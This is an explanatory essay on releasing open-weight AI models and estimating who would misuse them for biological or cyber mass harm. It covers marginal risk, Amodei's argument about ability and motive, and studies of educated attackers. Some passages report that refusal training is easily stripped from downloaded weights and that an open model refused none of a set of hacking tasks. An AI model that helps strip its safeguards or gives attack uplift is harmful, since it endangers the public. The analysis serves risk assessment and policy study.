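# Open release of capable AI models and the people who would misuse them

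## Why an open release depends on assumptions about misusers

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People can use a hosted model only through its developer's servers, where the developer can watch what they do and stop them. Both kinds of model can write software, explain scientific papers and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and both can help misusers, meaning people or groups who deliberately use a model to cause harm. The developer of a hosted model can learn about its misusers as they appear, but the developer of an open-weight model has to estimate before publication who they will be, what they will want and how much the model will help them.

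### What the weights are

A language model converts text into numbers, performs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them, and converts the result back into text. The model's weights, or parameters, are the multipliers in that series. Training adjusts them until the output is good, so they contain whatever the model has learned. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Anyone with a file of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

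Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts hardly matter for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and change its behaviour with further training. Access ranges from systems that a company keeps for its own staff to unrestricted downloads. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the important line at the point where the public can download the weights, because the developer can no longer control their use after that.

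### What a developer gives up by publishing

With a hosted model, every request and answer passes through machines the developer controls or can supervise. The developer can log them, screen them with classifiers (programs that flag dangerous content), ban an account, or keep the riskiest functions for customers whose identity it has checked. When somebody finds a way around a filter, the developer can update it for all users at once. It can also withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats these options as permanently lost once the weights are released.

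Developers may still be able to monitor some use of an open model. Many people run open-weight models through cloud companies that offer them ready-made, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that developers could arrange some oversight with those companies, but a misuser doesn't have to use them. The largest models need a lot of hardware, which shuts out many people for a time. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in its running list of findings *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best systems within a year or less.

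Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but this behavior depends on the weights, so anyone who can alter the weights can remove it. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same view in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a leading Chinese open-weight model. Few users would have to remove the refusals themselves, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of copies without them, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel.

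A developer can try to leave the dangerous ability out of a model. Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. Constantin reports that on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version solved 81%, and K3 solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore eliminated about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot offered the model on its own servers from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, so it could still have withdrawn the model during those twelve days.

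Licence terms do little to control how people use a model. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade. Limiting downloads to approved people has also worked poorly. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in early 2023, and the weights soon spread well beyond them.

### What open release offers

Users want suppliers to give up some of this control. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone, and no supplier can change or retire the model it depends on. Amazon (2026) said it published its Ergo model partly because customers want to control their own AI.

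Researchers also benefit, because they need the weights to study how models work inside and to run experiments that others can repeat after a company retires its hosted version. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models spread decisions about acceptable behaviour beyond a few companies and increase competition among firms building on them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. Its examples of independence include speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a Swiss national model trained on public supercomputers. Defenders against attack may also gain from access, though how much is disputed. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that few studies measure the effect of open-weight models themselves, so the economic case rests mostly on inference from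 older open-source software.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Open-weight models are only months behind hosted models, so developers have little time to learn from the misuse of hosted models before comparable ones can be downloaded. In the newest general estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests and looked back to the first publicly available hosted model that had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest from the United States, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

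These figures may make the open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model towards public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In Amazon's recent results, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on a public coding test and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's hosted model, scored 75.2. On software tasks that Amazon keeps private, K3.1 Pro scored 58.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 78.7. Amazon competes with both companies, but its results show a similar pattern to the earlier analysis. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they have not released.

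In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models lagged hosted models by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Two hosted models had made an unusually large jump that spring, and AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat it. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's open-weight model had matched a hosted model from June on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. AISI judged that the lag had broadly held. Moonshot's model refused none of the tasks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, contrasts this with Anthropic's approach of restricting access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests.

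AISI warns against carrying its cyber results over to other capabilities, so they are no guide to the lag in biology.

### Ability, motive and the risk a release adds

Ability is the skill, money and access needed to carry out a given harm. A locksmith, for example, could burgle most houses on a street. Motive is the desire to cause that harm. A neighbour with a grudge may want to burgle a house without being able to open the lock. The attempt rate is the share of a group that would try to cause the harm in a given year. Many shop workers have at some point felt like emptying the till, but very few do it in any one year.

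Uplift is how much using the AI model raises a person's chance of success. If a home cook's soufflé rises one time in five without help and three times in five with a chef on the telephone, the chef provides an uplift of 40 percentage points. A model's uplift depends on who is using it. A novice, someone with at most a general technical education, may lack things that an expert trained in the specific field already has. Uplift may also depend on whether the user is a lone actor (an individual or very small group that no organisation or state directs) or has an institution's money and staff.

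Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models make possible. A shop that starts selling crowbars adds little to the risk of burglary if the shop next door has sold them for years. Kapoor and colleagues introduced this test into the debate over open models. They asked how much these models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that posed by hosted models and older technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had mostly failed to assess marginal risk clearly.

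A simple product shows how the terms fit together:

expected successful attacks per year = people in the group × attempt rate × chance of success

Suppose that in a group of 100,000 people, one in 100,000 tries to cause harm in a given year, with a 2% chance of success. The expected rate is one success every fifty years. A model that raises the chance of success to 10% increases this to one every ten years. If the true attempt rate is ten times higher than the developer assumed, the expected rate with the model is one success a year. An error in the assumed attempt rate changes the estimate by the same factor, however carefully the developer has measured the model. The calculation also assumes that people who try are about as capable as the rest of the group. The result changes if skilled people are more or less likely than others to want to do harm.

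The baseline matters as much. If an earlier open-weight model had already raised the chance of success to 9% and the new release adds one percentage point, the marginal risk is small even though the total risk is not. Zhang observes that evaluators often struggle to agree on what to compare a model with. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases can add up to a large change even though each one passes the marginal-risk test.

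### Why the question concerns large-scale harm

Kapoor and colleagues' survey included scams, disinformation and sexual images made without consent. These harms are serious, but there is no need to guess whether people want to cause them. Many fraudsters are active, and banks and police see enough cases to notice when methods change. The loss from any one case is usually limited, so defences can be adjusted after the first failures.

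Attempts to kill thousands of people or disable essential services are rare, so there is little experience from which to estimate how often they will occur, and one success may do more damage than years of ordinary crime. Biological and cyber attacks receive most of the attention. A disease can spread far beyond the place of its release, and an attacker can repeat a working software attack against many networks with little extra effort. Zhang concentrates on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and finds that nearly all developers' safety frameworks cover both areas. These frameworks are published policies stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards or limits on release. Much cybercrime is ordinary fraud committed with computers, and the few people who would use the same skills to cause far greater damage are harder to assess.

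### Correcting a wrong guess

A developer might wrongly assume that almost nobody with advanced training in biology would use its model to prepare an attack. If it hosts the model, it may discover the mistake from users' requests. It can then ban those users, tighten the filters, limit biological questions to vetted laboratories or take the model offline. This may not work, because a careful misuser may look like a student and the harm may come before the ban, but the developer has some chance of noticing its error and limiting the harm.

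When a model's weights are public, the developer does not normally see users' requests and may first learn from an attack that its assumptions about misusers were wrong. It then has no way to act on the copies already in circulation. Those assumptions also have to hold for longer, because people can keep improving a published model with further training and better supporting software. The developer therefore has to predict what unknown users will do with versions of the model it has never tested.

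A developer that withholds its model's weights this year can still publish them next year, when defences may be better or the evidence clearer, but it cannot undo a release. Researchers and businesses go without the model while the developer waits.

How much a delay improves safety depends on other developers. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a rival may soon publish an equivalent model, which would reduce the marginal risk of releasing the withheld one. AISI still values those months because they give defenders time to prepare. Özcan and colleagues point out that no shared standard governs these decisions, so each developer relies on its own judgment. If one capable developer expects misusers to be few or unskilled and releases its model, misusers gain access to those capabilities even if every other developer withholds its own.

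## The argument that people able to do great harm rarely want to

The simple estimate of successful attacks assumes that the people who try are about as capable as everyone else. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that they are probably less capable. He had warned for years about AI helping people make biological and chemical weapons (Fortune, 2026). The essay explains why he thinks so few people have caused such harm so far, and how AI could change that.

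### Amodei's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability. A violent, isolated person can attack a school, but probably can't make a nuclear weapon or start an epidemic.
2. The ability takes long training. Amodei's example of someone who might manage to release a plague is an unusually resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate.
3. People who complete such training tend to be disciplined and stable, and they have careers to lose.
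4. Motive and ability therefore seldom meet in one person. Amodei suggests that they may even be "negatively correlated", meaning that people who have one are less likely than average to have the other.
5. Capable AI gives the ability to people who already have the motive.

Amodei has in mind help that goes well beyond facts, which he compares to technical support for someone who doesn't understand computers. The model would guide a person of average ability through a difficult process over weeks or months, working out what had gone wrong whenever a step failed. A violent loner would then have a virologist's ability without a virologist's temperament or prospects. Amodei says this would "break the correlation between ability and motive". He fears that many such people exist and that one of them will eventually act. He thinks an attack probably wouldn't come as soon as one became widely possible,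 but he sees a serious risk across millions of users over a few years. Biology worries him most, though he applies the same reasoning to any field where great destruction now requires great skill.

Amodei accepts that some highly able people have wanted to kill, but treats them as rare exceptions. He names the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated seems to contradict him. He replies that the people who succeed at a very difficult attack will be skilled, however uncommon the motive is among skilled people. In the same way, nearly everyone who has climbed Everest is very fit, but this doesn't show that fit people are especially likely to want to climb it. This reply covers only difficult attacks, and many terrorist attacks take little skill. If the people who carried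 those out were also highly educated, that would need another explanation.

### Earlier versions

Amodei takes the idea from Bill Joy, a computer scientist who helped found Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) compared twentieth-century weapons with the technologies he expected in the twenty-first century. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons usually required large organisations. Joy thought genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) would require only knowledge. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared it would empower "extreme individuals". Engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves, so a small act could have very large effects.

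Joy's argument is about ability. He assumes that extreme individuals exist and does not suggest that scientific training makes people less likely to be among them. He attributes the absence of a catastrophe to chance, writing that "we're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist", whereas Amodei offers a reason for it. Amodei also finds Joy too pessimistic and rejects his proposal to give up whole areas of technology.

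Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has put forward a version of this argument that doesn't depend on anyone's personality. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods of AI risk analysis, summarises it as the claim that hardly any of the people who know how to make a biological weapon want to use one, and that AI could give the know-how to people who do. Karnofsky's own paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), describes a model that could stand in for an expert adviser and so greatly expand the number of people able to produce such weapons. Later that year, his *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) described how researchers were trying to estimate the effect by taking past catastrophes and asking how the risk of similar ones would change if more people were capable of causing them. None of that work had yet led to a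 detailed public report.

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says there is little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it and are busy with other things. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article written partly in response to Amodei, he says that people should first ask of terrorism "why there is so little of it". The article adds that motivated people rarely have the expertise and resources. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation. These views are compatible, because even a motive found in only one in a million adults would belong to 1,000 adults in every billion.

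### How the correlation affects the numbers

Probability theory gives an exact rule for how often two traits occur together:

share both able and willing = P(able) × P(willing) + covariance

P(able) is the share of people who are able to do great harm, and P(willing) is the share who want to. Their product is the overlap expected by chance. The covariance is the true overlap minus that product. It is zero if the traits are independent, positive if able people are more likely than others to be willing, and negative if they are less likely. Amodei's claim about trained people is that the covariance is negative.

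If 1 in 10,000 people in a population of 1 billion adults is able to do great harm and 1 in a million is willing, 100,000 are able and 1,000 are willing. If the traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, and about nine in ten such populations would contain nobody with both. If able people instead have the stable lives Amodei describes, and only 1 in 10 million of them is willing, the expected number falls to 0.01. The change of minus 0.09 people is the covariance between the two traits multiplied by the population.

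If AI then gives a tenth of all adults the ability, regardless of motive, it gives it to 100 of the 1,000 willing people, and the overlap rises from 0.01 to 100, a 10,000-fold increase. Ability has become 1,000 times as common, which multiplies the overlap by 1,000, and the loss of the negative correlation multiplies it by another ten. Amodei's conclusion would therefore hold even if trained people had always been as willing to kill as anyone else, because the overlap would still have risen from 0.1 to 100.

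The correlation may also persist after capable AI arrives. A model can supply knowledge without supplying patience, money or somewhere to work, and violent people may lack these more often than other people do. The last column of the table assumes that this disadvantage is constant, with the odds of being able (the number of able people for each unable one) ten times lower among willing people than among everyone else.

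| Share of adults who are able | Able and willing, if the traits are independent | Able and willing, if willing people have a tenth of the odds of being able |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 91 |
| 9 in 10 | 900 | 474 |
| 99 in 100 | 990 | 908 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When one adult in ten is able, this disadvantage still reduces the overlap from 100 people to 11. It makes little difference when 99% are able, and none when everyone is, because the overlap then includes every willing person.

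These figures are not forecasts of attacks. People with a motive may never try, and Amodei himself thinks the best objection to his case is that they may not choose this kind of attack even when they could carry it out. The example also treats people as either able or unable to succeed, when in practice they have a greater or smaller chance of success. And it leaves out the better tools AI would give police, laboratories and health services over the same period.

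The real shares are very uncertain. Abi Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports two estimates of how many Americans have the means to misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and thought that including industry could multiply that number by 1.5 to 3. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. He gave more weight to one difficult laboratory step, and to how few people could work on a long project without colleagues noticing. Among roughly 265 million American adults, the estimates run from about 1 in 9,000 to fewer than 1 in 6 million, so the example's figure of 1 in 10,000 is near the top of the range. Counting the people willing to do such harm would be harder still, because people hide the motive and may not form it until shortly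 before they act.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), John Sotos applied a similar calculation to the most extreme harm, the end of civilisation. He multiplied the number of people able to cause it by the yearly chance that each of them would. He counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques over eight years as a pool from which able people might come, but noted that far fewer engineer organisms. If 10,000 people were able and each had a 1-in-10-million chance of acting in a given year, the risk would reach 1% within ten years. If a million people were able, each person's yearly chance would have to be below 1 in a billion to keep the risk that low. Sotos doubted that human nature would allow such a small chance.

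### Does training select stable people or change them?

Amodei gives no data on how many trained biologists want to kill, so his account of them rests on its plausibility and the rarity of attacks. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes only that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use such a weapon.

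That record is good evidence that the motive is rare among biologists, but poor evidence that it is rarer among them than among other people. At the current rate, universities award 250,000 of these doctorates in 25 years. If the holders were as willing as the general public in the example, at 1 in a million, the expected number of willing people among them would be 0.25. Attacks would therefore be scarce with or without a negative correlation between ability and willingness. Even if none of the 250,000 had ever wanted to attack anyone, the usual statistical test could not rule out a true rate as high as 1 in 83,000.

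If trained people are less willing to do great harm, it may be because years of slow, supervised work drive away those who are impulsive or unstable, so that the people who finish were never likely to be violent. Or the training may change people by giving them colleagues, professional standards and a future they value. Amodei's description covers both explanations, since he mentions a stable personality as well as a promising career.

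Each explanation supports his fear about AI, for a different reason. If universities mainly screen out unstable people, those people still exist, and a capable model could give them the ability they failed to acquire. If training changes people, the model lets an angry twenty-year-old gain the ability without the ten years among colleagues that might have changed his or her outlook. The explanations differ more in what they imply about existing experts. A stable personality will probably survive the loss of a job, but restraint that comes from having a good career may not.

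Some people may also train because they already want to do harm, a case Sotos considers. Such a person is almost certain to act, so a low average risk across the profession is not reassuring if the profession includes even one of them. People like this raise the covariance in the formula. Long training currently discourages them because their motive has to last through years of study, and AI would shorten that time.

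### Who is deterred by having much to lose

The prospect of losing a career deters people who expect to be alive and free to enjoy it. It means little to somebody who plans to die in the attack, and it may not outweigh a grievance that matters more to the attacker than anything else. Amodei says a highly trained attacker would need to be driven by malice, intense grievance or instability. Ordinary deterrence works least well on people in those states, so the stability of most experts is weak evidence about the few who might act.

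A person's circumstances can also change after their training ends. Joy recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a disease in revenge. The story is invented, but it points to a real weakness in the argument, because a person can lose everything that held them back in a single day and still have all of their skill.

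An average can hide how unevenly the risk is spread. Suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 able people in the example each have a 1-in-20-million chance of being willing to do great harm, while the other 1,000, whose lives have recently fallen apart, each have a 1-in-200,000 chance. The expected number of willing people is still about 0.01, but about half of it comes from 1% of the group. A developer that assumed everyone was like the typical scientist would be right about nearly all of them but would underestimate the total risk by about half.

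AI may change these circumstances. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI is changing labour markets, institutions and personal relationships fast enough to create conditions for political violence, whether or not violent people use it. Olvera raises the possibility that large economic shifts will leave more people disgruntled enough to take an interest in biological weapons. P(willing) would then rise along with P(able), whereas the usual calculation holds P(willing) fixed. If scientists were among those who lost their careers, the negative correlation between ability and willingness could also weaken without any novice gaining new skills. These are conjectures, and they make past attack rates a less reliable guide to the future.

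### What the argument implies for open release

The argument is reassuring while AI models are weak. A model that helps only people with advanced training is helping a group in which presumably few want to do great harm. A model that explains textbook biology but leaves a novice unable to finish the work adds nobody to the group of people who are both willing and able to do such harm. Once a model can guide a novice through all of the work, the same argument favours caution. A model can also reach that point after its release, as people improve the copies they have downloaded.

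The Carnegie Endowment paper turns this into a conditional rule. Developers would test for a "tripwire" capability, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model had that capability could offer it only if determined people would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. An open release would break both conditions. The rule does not limit the release of models below the tripwire.

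Safeguards on hosted models, such as filters, bans and identity checks, can make a model less useful to people with a harmful motive than to everyone else. In the formula, this creates a new negative correlation between ability and willingness, replacing the one that training used to provide. If the safeguards cut willing people's odds of becoming able by a factor of ten, a model that enabled a tenth of all adults would produce 11 people who were both able and willing, instead of 100. An open-weight model offers the same help to everyone who can run it.

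Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who blogs as thezvi, replied to Amodei's essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks people can get round the safeguards on any hosted model, but that most would-be attackers won't make the effort, so making misuse difficult and annoying helps for now. He sums up the case against Amodei as "People Don't Do Things", and adds that the few who do try are usually bad at it. He accepts much of this but takes limited comfort from it, because the damage from such attacks follows a power law, in which a few events cause most of the total harm. Years with few competent attempts are therefore weak evidence of how bad the first successful one will be.

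*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs would kill around 100,000 more people a year, in expectation, than offering such models only through well-guarded hosting. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19. An extra 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths, the paper's figure for COVID-19, comes to only 30,000 a year, so the full estimate requires a higher probability or deadlier outbreaks. It also depends heavily on how many slightly competent bioterrorists exist, which Amodei and his critics disagree about.

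*Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), a short response by a writer at the University of Virginia, agrees that the essay's central point for biosecurity is the changing relationship between motive and ability. It concludes that controlling information won't be enough and recommends further defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks sooner. Both measures would work whether an attacker used an open-weight model or a hosted one.

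Most of the biosecurity experts that Transformer interviewed worry more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. The article suggests that an embittered virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same model. Amodei agrees that AI could help experts do more damage, but he gives most weight to the much larger number of people without training. In the worked example, once AI has made a tenth of adults able to do great harm, there are 10,000 willing novices for every willing expert. The novices would pose the greater danger unless their chance of success was less than one ten-thousandth of an expert's. If AI leaves novices below that level, most of the remaining danger comes from trained people, and the case for open release depends on the assumption that they rarely want to do harm.

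## What past attackers show about skill and motive

If Amodei is right that trained people rarely want to do great harm, few of them should appear among past attackers. In several well-studied groups, though, the attackers had more schooling than the people around them. This is evidence against the idea that education makes people peaceful. It is a weaker test of Amodei's claim, because most of the research covers secondary schooling and first degrees, and most of the attacks were shootings and bombings. Very few people with the training to start an epidemic appear in any record of violence.

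### Schooling and political violence

In 2003 the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Maleckova examined the common belief that poverty and ignorance cause terrorism. Using biographies, they compared 129 fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite movement, who died between 1982 and 1994 with about 121,000 Lebanese people aged 15 to 38. Some 28% of the fighters were poor, against 33% of the population, a gap small enough to be due to chance. About 47% of the fighters had reached secondary school or beyond, against 38% of the population. University attendance was about the same, at 14% of the fighters and 15% of the population.

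The biographies came from Hezbollah's own newspaper, and only 78 of them gave the fighter's education. Many of the men died attacking military posts, which not everyone would call terrorism. Once the two economists controlled for age and region, neither poverty nor schooling had a clear effect across Lebanon as a whole. They concluded that education and terrorism have little direct connection, so there is also little support here for the idea that ordinary schooling keeps people from terrorism.

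Opinion polls come closer to measuring motive, because they include people who never attack anyone. Krueger and Maleckova analysed a December 2001 poll of about 1,350 Palestinian adults, in which support for armed attacks on Israeli targets rose from 72% among illiterate respondents to 86% among those with secondary schooling. But most people who approve of an attack would never carry one out.

The gap is wider among suicide bombers. *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) used Israeli security records on 148 Palestinians who carried out or attempted suicide bombings between 2000 and 2005. Of these, 18% had gone beyond high school, compared with 8% of the Palestinian population. On those figures, people with higher education were about two and a half times as likely as others to become bombers. The comparison is rough because the bombers' average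 age was 21, while the 8% covers the whole population.

Whether violent extremists are more educated than their peers depends on the country and the cause. *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) covers 404 members of violent Islamist groups in Muslim countries and 265 people involved in Islamist attacks or plots in the West. Of the 284 people in the first group whose education was known, 69% had at least started university, at a time when about 12% of young people in the Arab world did so. In the West the pattern seems to reverse. Gambetta and Hertog could confirm any university study for only 33 people in the second group, or 12.5%. They had no education data for most of the others, but they suspect that few of them had been to university, and about a fifth had criminal backgrounds. Far-right extremists also had little education in general,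 while the violent left-wing groups of the 1970s drew heavily on students.

### Engineers among extremists

Gambetta and Hertog identified what 178 of the university-educated militants in Muslim countries had studied. Of these, 78 (44%) were engineers, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries, so a militant's odds of being an engineer were about three and a half times a male student's. Among the 22 Western extremists whose subject was known, 13 were engineers. Even so, militants are a tiny share of all engineers.

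Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that violent groups chose recruits for technical skills such as bomb-making. A few specialists usually made the bombs, and many of the engineers in Hamas were managers. According to IMechE, the British institution for mechanical engineers, the pair's later research also found none.

In *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog favour a combination of two explanations for why engineers are overrepresented among violent Islamists. The first is that engineering may attract people who like order and clear answers, and who lean towards conservative and religious views. In a 1984 survey of American academics, 46% of male engineers described themselves as both conservative and religious, against 11% of male social scientists. This could explain why Gambetta and Hertog found no engineers in left-wing extremism, where students of the social sciences and humanities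 were prominent. The second is frustrated ambition. Engineering has high status in the Middle East and attracts very able students, many of whom then failed to get the careers they had expected.

Amodei's argument assumes that trained people have careers to lose, so frustrated ambition matters to it. In *Unemployment and Violent Extremism*, Abdel Jelil, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) found that unemployment among people with a given level of education in a given country helped to explain how many of them joined the Islamic State group (ISIS) as foreign recruits. A degree may do little to restrain someone who can't find work that uses it.

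One of Gambetta and Hertog's results does support Amodei. In non-violent Islamist parties and movements, people trained in medicine, pharmacology and science outnumbered engineers by 88 to 59, but in violent groups engineers outnumbered them by 78 to 23. Political anger among doctors and scientists seems to have led more often to ordinary politics. However, the two samples are not closely matched, because the non-violent one includes many members of parliament and party founders, who had more to lose than most activists.

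### How groups choose among volunteers

The people who carry out attacks for an organisation may be quite unlike those who volunteer. *The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) presents a mathematical model of a government, a terrorist organisation and its potential recruits. In the model, people with little ability or education are the most likely to volunteer, and the organisation then selects the most capable of them. When jobs are scarce, able people have less to give up by joining, so the organisation has better volunteers to choose from.

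Suppose an organisation has 10,000 sympathisers, of whom 1,000 are graduates. If 1% of the graduates and 3% of the others volunteer, the organisation can choose from 10 graduates and 270 non-graduates. If it needs 20 people and prefers graduates, it takes all 10 graduates and 10 of the others. Half of its attackers are then graduates, although graduates are a tenth of its sympathisers and were a third as likely as the others to volunteer. Ability and motive could therefore still be negatively correlated even if many past attackers were educated.

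Organisations have good reason to be selective. Benmelech and Berrebi counted 42 bombers who failed or were stopped by guards, soldiers or bystanders. Only 7% of these had gone beyond high school, compared with 23% of those who reached their targets. Roughly 3 of the 27 educated bombers failed, compared with 39 of the other 121. The study could not rule out that organisations gave their educated recruits easier missions.

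The effect of education on deaths is less clear. Benmelech and Berrebi's equation for all 148 bombers estimates that an educated bomber killed about 1.7 more people than an uneducated one in a large city and 2.3 fewer in a smaller place. They report four to six more deaths in large cities, but that figure omits a term in the equation that lowers the expected toll for educated bombers everywhere.

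Unemployment has the effect the model predicts. In a lecture covered in University of Chicago Magazine's *Tactical response*, Bueno de Mesquita described data from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. When unemployment rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), an attacker was 38% more likely to have a college education and 21% more likely to have a difficult target. *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism*, which covers all Palestinian suicide attackers from 2000 to 2006, also links economic conditions to attackers' characteristics.

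The evidence is mixed on whether more educated recruits are more likely to volunteer for suicide attacks. Morris (2020), in *Who Wants to Be a Suicide Bomber?*, used ISIS personnel records to compare recruits who volunteered for suicide attacks with those who joined as ordinary fighters. Recruits with more education were less likely to volunteer, as the model would predict. But Quartz reports that a World Bank study of 3,803 foreign recruits to ISIS found that the share choosing suicide missions rose with education. Both studies cover only people who had already joined ISIS, so neither can show whether education made people less likely to join.

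Nobody screens lone actors, so they should be less capable on average than members of organisations if Bueno de Mesquita is right about volunteers. The best-known lone attackers are exceptions, and they may be well known partly because they were unusually capable.

### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After years of pursuing other leads, the FBI used genetic tests to link the spores to a flask in the care of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He had a doctorate and had worked on anthrax vaccines for about two decades. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

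No court ever tested the evidence against Ivins. In 2011, a US National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. Ivins is therefore a suspect, though he is the only one the government still names.

If he was guilty, he carried out the attack despite having nearly everything that is supposed to restrain a trained person, including a family, a secure post and the respect of his colleagues. Investigators pointed to a long history of mental illness, and suggested that he feared for the future of his vaccine programme and hoped an attack would revive interest in it. If they were right, the fear of losing his career was part of his motive and made him more dangerous.

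The sender may not have wanted to kill many people. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, which is strange advice from someone who wanted as many deaths as possible. The attacks are good evidence that an expert may be willing to use a biological weapon, but weaker evidence that one may want to cause a catastrophe.

### Theodore Kaczynski

Theodore Kaczynski entered Harvard at 16, took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan and taught at Berkeley. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. He wanted to bring down industrial society. Police arrested him in 1996, after his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing in a manifesto that newspapers had published.

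Ted Kaczynski's education gave him little of the skill he used. He taught himself to make bombs, and more than seven years passed before one of them killed anybody. A doctorate in an unrelated subject may indicate intelligence and patience, but it doesn't provide the skill for a particular attack. He had also given up his career nine years before the first bomb, so he still had a professor's abilities but no longer had the position that might have restrained him.

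Working alone helped Ted Kaczynski avoid arrest for almost 18 years. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites research in which lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for members of groups. A group can combine its members' skills, but each extra person increases the risk of discovery. Righetti uses Kaczynski and Aum Shinrikyo as the standard examples of attackers who might have turned to viruses if modern biology had been more accessible to them. Nobody can check this, but Kaczynski's hostility to modern society was broad enough to make it plausible.

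### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted the end of the world. It attracted science and medical graduates from some of the country's best universities. After its candidates lost badly in the 1990 parliamentary election, its leaders began trying to make weapons of mass destruction. Righetti estimates that they spent about $60 million in today's money on these weapons, out of total wealth of $500 million to $2 billion.

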